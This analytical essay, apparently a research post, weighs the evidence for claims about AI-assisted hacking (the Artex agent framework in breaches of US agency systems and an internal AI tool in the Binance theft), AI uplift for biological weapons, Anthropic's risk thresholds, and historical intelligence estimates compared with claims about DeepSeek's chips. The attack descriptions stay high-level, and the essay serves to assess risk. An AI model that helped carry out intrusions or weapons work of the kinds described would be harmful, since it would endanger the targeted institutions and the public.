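That was true of 2025 models, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview could sometimes complete AISI's simulated attack on an undefended network by itself. This makes a high degree of automation in later attacks much easier to believe, but it doesn't show how much an older model did in September 2025.

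### Artex and the intelligence agencies

In the summer of 2026 a Chinese engineer released Artex, a free program that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. He intended it for testing defences, but hackers adapted it. Artex doesn't include an AI model, so the user connects one. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Artex typically tries many exploits for publicly known flaws that the target hasn't fixed.

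On 24 November, The New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a system that the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies use to analyse public and commercial information. By then, break-ins at an FBI crime database and the Agriculture Department had also been reported. On 4 December, the Times reported that China-linked hackers were probably responsible for all three. The published statements vary widely in strength.

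| Statement | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| Criminals and states use Artex against government agencies, and some intrusions reach privileged access in under three hours | The FBI, in a published alert of 13 November about the tool in general |
| The FBI had "an incident" | Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, on television |
| Somebody disrupted an unclassified network, and classified systems were unaffected | An unnamed CIA official; an unnamed ODNI official also said classified systems had not been disrupted |
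| The intruders exposed some unclassified information | Anonymous officials and others familiar with the matter |
| The intruders used Artex on the agencies' system | Some of those people, who *believed* it in November |
| China-linked hackers broke into that system | Anonymous officials, "quite confident" by December |
| They also used Artex on the FBI database and at the Agriculture Department | Some officials and experts, who thought it likely |

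The FBI's alert is the only official document here that covers what the tool can do, and it predates the reports about the intelligence agencies. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the FBI also says Artex lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. The FBI has presumably seen real cases, which are better evidence than a demonstration. But Greig doesn't report how many intrusions took under three hours, what access the attackers had at the start, or how similar people fared without the tool.

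The breach itself is well supported, even though the CIA declined to comment to several news organisations. *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (Inquisitr, 2026) quotes the CIA official's statement, which the Washington Examiner had obtained. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) confirmed the breach through one unnamed source, and *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cited two people. Some of these sources may be the same people. The search-engine summary of Starks's article, however, attributes the confirmation to the CIA and ODNI.

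The role of Artex is much less certain. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) noted the day after the first report that neither the CIA nor ODNI had confirmed that the tool was used or named a culprit, and that nobody had published how the hackers got in. Nobody has said publicly which model the hackers connected to Artex, although the model could matter more than Artex itself. The FBI found that attackers mostly used cheap Chinese models, but Artex also works with Claude and GPT.

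The evidence about who was responsible also depends partly on the evidence about which tool was used. In November, two of the Times's sources counted the use of Artex among the signs pointing to China, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), The Straits Times' reprint of the Times article. That is a weak sign, because anyone could download Artex until its developer removed it in October, copies still circulate, and a security firm found over 1,600 of its control panels exposed on the internet.

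Officials may have had better evidence by December. SpyCloud, a security firm, had given the Times research from a server that the hackers seemed to have rented, the kind of trace Anthropic's critics had wanted. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), officials were "quite confident" about who had attacked the agencies' system but thought it only likely that Artex was used on the FBI database; a headline that combines the two claims makes the second seem as certain as the first.

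Some outlets also described the target as more secret than it was. Reuters, relaying the Times, wrote of "sensitive networks" and said that it could not verify the report. The Jerusalem Post ran that Reuters story as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, with a headline that referred to "classified CIA, FBI systems", although every account of the CIA breach had described an unclassified system. A reader could easily confuse the breach in that headline with the NSA's test in which authorised human testers used Mythos on classified networks.

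It is also unclear how serious the breaches were. Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026), a translation of the December article, reports that nobody knew whether the hackers had gone beyond the opportunistic probing of earlier years. Officials found it unusual for so many intrusions to succeed at once, and thought AI had most likely made this possible. That is plausible, since AI tools can work quickly on many targets. But Joe Lin, whose company Twenty develops offensive hacking tools, told Nextgov/FCW that this speed comes with less stealth and depth. If Artex got in through a flaw that the agencies had failed to repair, an ordinary scanner might also have found it, but later.

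The breach could still do harm. Ben Bernstein of the security firm Huntress told Starks that an intruder who sees what analysts search for learns what American intelligence cares about and what it is missing, without opening a classified file. He also said such systems are hard to protect because they have to stay connected to the internet.

### The Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. A timeline from the company's investigation shows roughly where AI was used. According to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report, the attack began in June, when an employee downloaded a tool the hackers had tampered with. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after interviewing for a fake job, which included a video meeting with the supposed chief executive. On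 20 October, the attackers used a compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later, they drained 233 million units of one currency from five of the exchange's wallets in four minutes.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. Most of the timeline comes from Binance, which has some interest in portraying its attackers as patient and clever.

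Most of these steps needed no AI, and the only AI tool in the timeline belonged to Binance. Criminals were using false job offers and tampered software long before they had language models. The attack took about four months or more, and the hackers spent most of that time gaining access to people's computers. The four minutes at the end are weak evidence of AI use, because an ordinary script can move money that fast.

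AI appears in only one of the four main steps, but its importance depends on whether the attackers could have reached the two developers some other way. If they could have, the AI tool saved them a few days at most; otherwise, the theft depended on it. Binance would have to disclose what else the compromised computer could access for anyone to tell which is true.

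## Test tubes at the White House and trials of biological help

In 2023, officials who worried that AI might help somebody make a biological weapon had to judge the danger from demonstrations and tests. Unlike investigators of the Binance theft, they had no attack to reconstruct.

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, gave them a demonstration that spring. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), he carried a black box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube onto the White House grounds. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic "if assembled correctly", and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe.

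In *Biological weapons from AI?*, the chemistry blogger Chemjobber (2024) quotes more of the article. The chatbot was Claude, and Anthropic had let Casagrande tell the government whatever he found. To make his point, he had Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), buy the synthetic DNA for one of the pathogens Claude had suggested. Claude had also offered tips on buying it. The materials could not infect anyone without technical laboratory work.

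Dance's New York Times article, *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, gives a different version. In that account, Esvelt himself asked ChatGPT for help, filled the tubes and packed the box, and a colleague then took it to the White House. Both accounts may be partly right, since two scientists could easily have asked two chatbots. But the episode is poor evidence about either company's model until it is clear which one gave the recipe.

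Other writers have exaggerated the story further. Hiebert (2025), in *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon*, called the DNA "chemical ingredients" and wrote that the stunt confirmed that "anyone with an internet connection" could now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. But a former weapons inspector and an MIT professor carried out the stunt, and they didn't create a weapon. Hiebert also mentions that OpenAI had found GPT-4 only marginally more useful than internet searches for this purpose, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

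### What the box left open

Casagrande and Esvelt knew what to ask and could recognize a wrong answer, which a beginner might not notice. Esvelt's job probably also made it easier to buy the materials, because a DNA supplier has little reason to be suspicious of an MIT genetic engineer.

The published accounts of the box also give no baseline for how far the two men would have got with a search engine and a library. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) argued that there wasn't yet enough evidence that chatbots raised the risk compared with ordinary searching. Chemjobber thought university libraries were probably a much better source for a would-be attacker.

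Most of the difficult work would have come after the purchase. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that each later step needs different specialists, with hands-on knowledge that a model can't replicate. Chemjobber exaggerated in writing that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak, since DNA ordered for a particular pathogen is much closer to that pathogen than a steak is.

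The box was arguably better evidence about the companies that sell DNA. If Esvelt could easily buy the ingredients of a dangerous pathogen, that is a weakness whether the list came from Claude or from a textbook. But his identity matters here too, because a supplier that checked the order carefully might still have approved him as a customer.

The government acted on this weakness in October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on AI (Federal Register, 2023). Its biological provisions, listed in CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, covered tests of what models can do, reports from developers and the sale of synthetic DNA. The following April, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) encouraged suppliers to screen their orders.

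The box plausibly influenced the order, which came about half a year after the briefing, but it is hard to say how much. OpenAI and the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had raised similar concerns, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had warned Congress in July. These warnings were not all independent. Anthropic had hired Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, to spend more than 150 hours testing Claude for harmful biological information, so Amodei and Casagrande were probably relying partly on the same tests.

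President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that his administration sharply cut research into defences against biological weapons, and that early staff cuts depleted its expertise in the field. By August 2026 the White House was working to strengthen those defences again.

### A trial with a comparison group

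Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, told senators that his firm had run controlled experiments for AI developers as well as red-teaming their models. To measure uplift, an experimenter can divide the success rate of people who have the model by the success rate of similar people who don't. A demonstration doesn't measure uplift because it shows one success and leaves out the failures.

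In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured both rates in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally catch dangerous requests. Everyone first had four hours of training in using such models.

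The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials that don't cause disease. They worked alone, without written procedures, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). In the table, a ratio above 1 means the group with models did better.

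| Outcome | Success rate with models ÷ without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells (core) | 1.25 | 0.97–1.62 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 0.85 | 0.42–1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 1.54 | 0.72–3.29 |
| Measuring a sample | 1.58 | 0.57–4.43 |
| Measuring out liquids | 1.05 | 0.89–1.25 |

Every interval includes 1, so none of these differences is statistically significant. But the top interval is so wide that it is consistent with models cutting the success rate to a quarter of what it was without them, or raising it to about 17 per cent. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

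The trial was this imprecise because the tasks were harder than anyone expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them, and outside forecasters were also too optimistic. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Several secondary results favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 69 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55 per cent without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80 per cent and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference. However, the researchers tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for this because they considered each task a distinct skill. If the models made no difference, four independent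 tests would still produce at least one statistically significant result about 19 per cent of the time.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned beforehand. They estimated that the models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86 per cent probability that the effect was positive. People with models were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results aren't independent, because the steps in each task follow one another and a participant who got far is counted again at every step.

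The models probably helped a little, mostly with getting started. In the DNA task, people with models placed their first orders sooner but weren't much quicker to order the right things, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about hands-on knowledge. But more than half of the beginners without AI managed to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor, so some of that knowledge may be easier to pick up than specialists think.

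### Experts and newer models

The trial tested beginners who worked alone for eight weeks, with mid-2025 models, in a laboratory that was not their own. A government worried about a hostile state's scientists learns little from it, because experts might gain either more or less from a model than beginners do. Experts ask better questions and spot wrong answers, but they also already know much of what a model would provide.

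Newer models could change the result for beginners too. Better models make fewer mistakes such as wrong sequences, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology tools that had already reduced these errors by early 2026. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Better written advice may help less with poor manual technique, though. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, since the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and didn't ask anyone to join the tasks into a single project.

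The findings of this trial and Anthropic's own trial in May 2025 could both be right, although they seem to conflict. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, people using Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial did 2.53 times as well on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and participants in the laboratory trial could use the same model. But Anthropic's trial seems to have scored written plans, as most published studies of this kind had done, and a person with a good plan can still fail in the laboratory. The figure of 2.53 also falls just inside the interval for the laboratory trial's main result, so the findings could be compatible even if both trials had measured the same thing.

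### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies have to decide how to release each new model without waiting for a trial like this one. In its report on Mythos 5.1, a successor to the models in the June export order, Anthropic describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a *known* weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of *new* weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

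In June, Anthropic had already found the higher threshold difficult to apply to Mythos 5. It called its verdict "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5, and later Opus 5, as having CB-1 capabilities, which is a precaution a company can take without proof. For Mythos 5.1, it wrote that it judged the model to *have* them, which is a capability claim. The change may only be loose drafting, but a headline such as "AI can help make bioweapons, company says" would fit the second statement much better than the first. The product page for the next version, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the company's models as having biology abilities advanced enough for people to misuse them to create dangerous weapons, which is vaguer than either statement.

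For Mythos Preview, Anthropic based these judgments on expert red-teaming, two uplift trials and a set of automated tests. An unofficial summary of the results, *Section 2*, reports that on one automated biology task the model's average score beat the 75th percentile of top American specialists but did not consistently match the 90th. This is relevant to CB-2 because the threshold concerns rare talent, but doing well on one computer task requires far less than running a weapons project.

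Anthropic can easily repeat an automated test on every new model, while a trial with people takes weeks. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the company depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers know, the newest automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026, before Mythos 5 came out. If the models improve faster than Anthropic can run trials with people, its verdicts will depend increasingly on older tests and expert opinion.

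The decision about CB-2 may matter less in practice than it seems. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic introduced protections against both kinds of risk for the Mythos 5 generation, although it thought the models had reached only the lower threshold. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on which obstacles a model removes for an attacker.

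Other developers were worried too. *How to solve AI biosecurity* reports that OpenAI had concluded by April 2025 that its models were approaching "high risk" in biology. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), citing the Financial Times, described technology firms in September as scrambling to reduce the danger, though this doesn't show how much their models help.

Anthropic also cites the intelligence agencies to support its restrictions. Its *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* quotes their 2026 threat assessment, which warns that advances such as synthetic biology and genome editing "could lead to novel biological threats", and notes that several states probably maintain weapons programmes. This supports the claim that dangerous users exist, but the quoted warning is about biotechnology and includes no estimate of what a chatbot would add to a state programme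 that already employs experts.

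## Soviet missiles and Chinese AI chips

In 1960, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready to fire by mid-1961. After satellites photographed the launch sites, the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers. American officials now make claims about AI chips that the Chinese company DeepSeek has allegedly hidden. These claims may be better founded than the missile forecasts, but they are harder to check because a missile site is much easier to recognise from above than a chip inside a building.

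### From factories to forecasts

The agencies combined their views in National Intelligence Estimates, secret reports in which any agency could record a dissent. In *National Intelligence Estimate Number 11-5-57* (1957), they judged that the Soviet Union had the scientists to design advanced missiles and the industry to mass-produce them, but that a shortage of electronic equipment would restrict production until about 1958.

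This was a judgment about what the Soviet Union *could* build. To forecast how many missiles it *would* have, analysts also had to assume when production would start, how fast the factories would work and how many launch sites would be ready. Suppose a factory can make ten missiles a month and starts in January 1960. By the end of June 1961 it will have made 180. If it starts a year late, it will have made 60. If Soviet leaders also want only three a month, because engineers are designing a better missile, it will have made 18, even though it could still make ten a month.

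The agencies knew how much depended on such assumptions, so in 1960 they described three possible Soviet missile programmes. According to the Office of the Historian's 1960 *National Intelligence Estimate*, by about mid-1961 programme B would give Soviet planners a good chance of severely damaging most American bomber bases in one salvo. Programme A would give them the same chance late that year. The much smaller programme C would threaten the main American cities sometime in 1961.

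The forecasts for mid-1961 fell as the date approached. The table draws on the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and three documents published by the Office of the Historian: an earlier *National Intelligence Estimate*, a September 1961 memorandum, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| When analysts made the estimate | Main figure for mid-1961 | Other views |
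|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 140–200 missiles on launchers | Army and Navy: about 140 |
| Later in 1960 | 150 missiles on launchers (CIA) | Army and Navy: 50; Air Force: 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers | From "a few" to 125 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers, as of that month | Air Force: about 50 |

In 1960 the agencies disagreed even more about mid-1963, when the Army and Navy expected the Soviets to have 200 missiles, the CIA 400 and the Air Force 700. The Air Force ran America's bombers and land-based ICBMs, so a large Soviet force strengthened its case for more of them, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. The estimates match those interests, but interests don't explain everything, because even the Army and Navy's figure of 50 for mid-1961 was at least double the true number. The contents page of the June 1961 estimate (CIA, 1961) lists a separate Army and Navy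 position, so the best guess that month, "a few", was probably theirs.

The public heard little of this argument. Newspaper columnists such as Joseph Alsop printed alarming leaked figures, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the charge that President Eisenhower had let a "missile gap" open. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, but he could not explain why without discussing what American spy planes had photographed.

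### What the photographs settled

The September 1961 estimate opens with the statement that "new information" had caused a sharp downward revision. Censors have blacked out the lines about the source, but much of the information came from CORONA, America's first spy satellites. Gresham, writing for Warfare History Network, reports that early CORONA satellites were unreliable and that bad weather could hide the ground from them.

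By the autumn, analysts had found five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes. Two were in places nobody had suspected, and many suspected places turned out to have none. Analysts could now forecast the number of launchers by counting building sites. For their low forecast for mid-1963, they assumed that the Soviet Union had six complexes under construction and would begin two more by the end of the year. Eight complexes with eight launchers each makes 64, and the 10 launchers they thought might already be working bring the total to 74. For the high forecast, they assumed eight complexes under construction, four more to come and 25 working launchers, which makes 121. The agencies rounded these to a range of 75 to 125.

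This forecast did well. A later *National Intelligence Estimate* from the Office of the Historian put the number of working launchers at 105 to 120 on 1 October 1963. The Air Force had forecast about 250 for mid-1963.

The Air Force kept its higher figures even after the photographs. It argued that the first Soviet ICBM had been available early and had performed well in tests, so the Soviet Union had probably deployed a substantial number. The other agencies agreed that the missile was powerful and reliable, but thought it too cumbersome to deploy widely. They believed Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and to hurry the next model. The photographs couldn't rule out the Air Force's view, because analysts claimed good coverage of only a little over half the area where ICBM sites were most likely. The estimate recorded the Air Force's dissent. Forty years later, some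 summaries of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons left such dissents out.

The same photographs supported the agencies' earlier estimate of about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could hit Europe but not America. Analysts kept essentially the same figure, with more confidence. They had therefore not exaggerated every Soviet weapon, but they had overestimated the missile that Soviet leaders had chosen not to build in large numbers.

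### The atomic test of 1949

A decade earlier the CIA had made the opposite mistake about the Soviet atomic bomb, also by reasoning from production. In 1946 its analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they thought mid-1950 was the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury 2005) describes their forecasts as becoming "more precise but less accurate".

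The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, a CIA office repeated its forecast that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, according to Burr (2009), an account published with a collection of declassified documents. Steury dates the forecast's last appearance to 24 August, but Burr cites the 20 September memorandum by number and date.

The analysts' main error concerned uranium. They trusted pre-war geological surveys that suggested the Soviet Union had little good ore, and believed export controls were keeping vital equipment out. But a source inside a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and it was enough to make up to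 60 tons of metal a month. Wartime aerial photographs of the plant backed up the source's production figures.

The analysts noticed the implication but rejected it because the estimated ore reserves couldn't support so large a programme. They treated their estimate of the reserves as a fixed limit, although it was the least reliable number in the calculation. Their error in 1949 was about Soviet capacity itself, whereas in the missile case analysts assumed that leaders would order as many missiles as the factories could make.

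On 3 September an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska caught radioactive dust on its filters. Because the detection network's 111 earlier alarms had all had natural causes, officials sent up more flights, asked the British to take their own samples, and had a private company and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analyse the dust separately. The Navy found more evidence in rainwater. The scientists concluded that the Soviet Union had exploded a plutonium bomb in the last days of August. These groups had physical samples and could check one another's results.

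President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. The CIA office that had repeated the 1953 date three days earlier was evidently out of touch with the people analysing the dust. The CIA's director later told Congress that the error was only a few months, which is true only if one measures from the earliest possible date rather than the most probable one.

### What officials said about DeepSeek

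DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with AI models that rivalled American ones and, by its account, had cost much less to train. People were curious about its chips because the United States had restricted sales to China of the H100, a powerful AI chip from the American company Nvidia, since 2022. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market, and the US government restricted that chip in 2023.

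In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to. The official also said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100 chips and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the export rules. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* carries the Reuters story.

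To support the claim of military help, the official said DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese army and related organisations, and had provided technology services to military research institutions. Reuters could not verify the records. A mention could mean only that a buyer wanted a computer able to run DeepSeek's models, which anybody can download. The official said the help went further than this, but the published account doesn't describe any particular contract.

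The claim that DeepSeek had "access to" large numbers of H100s didn't imply smuggling, because Chinese companies could legally rent the chips in data centres abroad. The official declined to say whether DeepSeek had evaded the rules, but NDTV wrote its own headline saying that it had. Three other sources told Reuters that DeepSeek owned H100s bought after the ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that a rival's chief executive had alleged. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100". DeepSeek and two Chinese ministries didn't respond.

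The next claims were about Blackwell, Nvidia's newest type of chip, which the United States barred Nvidia from shipping to China. In December 2025 The Information, a technology news site, cited unnamed sources who said that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres in other countries, let inspectors approve them, then taken them apart and shipped them to China (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025)).

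In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official refused to say how the government knew or how DeepSeek had got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek didn't respond. The Chinese embassy's quoted statement criticised American export controls in general terms but neither confirmed nor denied the claim.

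Reuters described the official's statement as government confirmation that DeepSeek had the chips. The statement shows that a senior official believed the story or wanted others to believe it. But since the official gave no source, readers can't tell whether the government had its own evidence or had heard from the same people as The Information. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs that it had used American chips. That may well be right, because a company that had broken the rules would want to hide it. But the prediction also means that finding no such signs in the finished model would not count against the claim.

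Representative John Moolenaar offered better evidence on a narrower point. In January 2026, he wrote to the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that he relied on documents his committee had obtained from Nvidia. The documents covered 2024, and Moolenaar acknowledged that there was no public sign of military use at that time. They are strong evidence that Nvidia gave technical help, but they can't show what the Chinese military did afterwards.

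### What outsiders could test

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the model's training at 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Critics who thought the true cost was much higher may therefore have been right without DeepSeek having lied, because they were counting more of the work.

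*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the number of hours with a general formula for training compute and gets about 2.5 million. This makes DeepSeek's figure plausible for a model of that size and design. But the formula relies on DeepSeek's own description of the model, and it can't identify which chips DeepSeek used.

In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). Its test of the new model, V4 Pro, is more informative. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, but CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro scored 32 per cent on a set of difficult hacking problems, against 71 per cent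 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

The Commerce Department also enforces the export controls and would like them to look effective. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some were not public, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained on those. CAISI also published the finding, awkward for the department, that V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American model on five of seven tests. In 2025 it had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than comparable American ones.

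None of this shows how DeepSeek trained V4, since a company with smuggled chips could still be eight months behind. The chips V4 can run on don't show this either, because a model can run on chips that weren't used to train it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that one technique for speeding up the model worked on chips from both Nvidia and the Chinese company Huawei, and CAISI ran the finished model on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells.

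According to a leak in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 recent Nvidia chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, calculated that these could plausibly handle users' requests and much of the later training. He found no proof that they had done the initial training, which needs the most computing power, and thought DeepSeek still appeared to reserve Nvidia chips for its most important runs. This fits the official's claim that DeepSeek used Nvidia chips, but it doesn't show that the chips were Blackwells or that they were smuggled.

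### Counting chips from orbit

Independent researchers can now buy satellite photographs far better than anything analysts had in 1961. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published for Epoch AI in November, estimates the computing power at one of China's largest AI sites. The site belongs to Huawei and is in Inner Mongolia, like the DeepSeek site that the American official described, but nobody has identified them as the same site.

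They began with the cooling equipment on the roofs, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they calculated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) then allows for reports that only about 76 per cent of the area's server racks were in use, and counts three of the four buildings as working. Cars were parked outside one of the three, and coloured streaks in the photographs showed that the cooling fans on all three were turning. These adjustments reduced the estimate to 170 megawatts.

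Cottier and Bye then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central figure is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Even the top of the range is only about 12 per cent, so the conclusion that Horinger is far behind doesn't require a precise count.

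The photographs are much weaker evidence about which chips are inside. Cottier and Bye inferred Huawei chips from the site's owner and from sales figures, which is sensible for a Huawei site but wouldn't work for a company accused of smuggling. Cooling equipment doesn't show which chips are inside either, because a building secretly filled with Blackwells would also need fans and cooling towers. The official also named only a region more than twice the size of France, so outsiders didn't know which building to look at. Soviet missile sites, by contrast, closely resembled the launch areas at test ranges that analysts had already studied.

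Counting chips doesn't show what people do with them, either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule requiring sellers to check their customers. An outsider would need a contract or a record of work done to test the claim about military help.

Estimates of production capacity are still useful for setting an upper limit on output. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of advanced memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. This avoids the missile-gap mistake because it doesn't assume that Huawei will build everything it can. But the limit itself could be wrong, as it was in the uranium estimate.

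### Which policies moved first

Officials built the air-sampling network before analysts expected a Soviet atomic test, but the biggest change in policy came after the test was detected in 1949. The discovery helped to prompt NSC 68, an April 1950 government report that called for massive military spending. In the missile case, President Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes in March 1961, six months before the agencies cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers. His defence secretary had already told reporters privately that there was no missile gap, so fear of one was probably not Kennedy's only reason.

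The main chip controls also came before the public claims about DeepSeek. Officials and their critics then used those claims to argue about whether to tighten or loosen the controls. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Chinese firms buy the H200, Nvidia's second most advanced chip, though shipments had stalled by February. Saif Khan, a former White House official, said that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how badly China lacked chips, and that H200s would be "a lifeline". David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, and Nvidia's chief executive argued that selling chips to China made Huawei less eager to catch up. The shortage Khan described is at least consistent with Epoch AI's figures, whether or not DeepSeek relied on smuggled Blackwells.

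The government's behaviour is weak evidence about the military claim. As of June 2025 it had not put DeepSeek on a trade blacklist, although doing so could have closed the legal route to renting American chips abroad. The State Department official said the department had "nothing to announce". Officials may have held back because of trade negotiations, because they could not use their evidence in public, or because they were less sure than the official sounded.

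## Iraq's weapons, 2002 to 2005

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably held 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. American and British forces invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that then searched the country, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stocks in the early 1990s and had not tried to make nuclear weapons since 1991.

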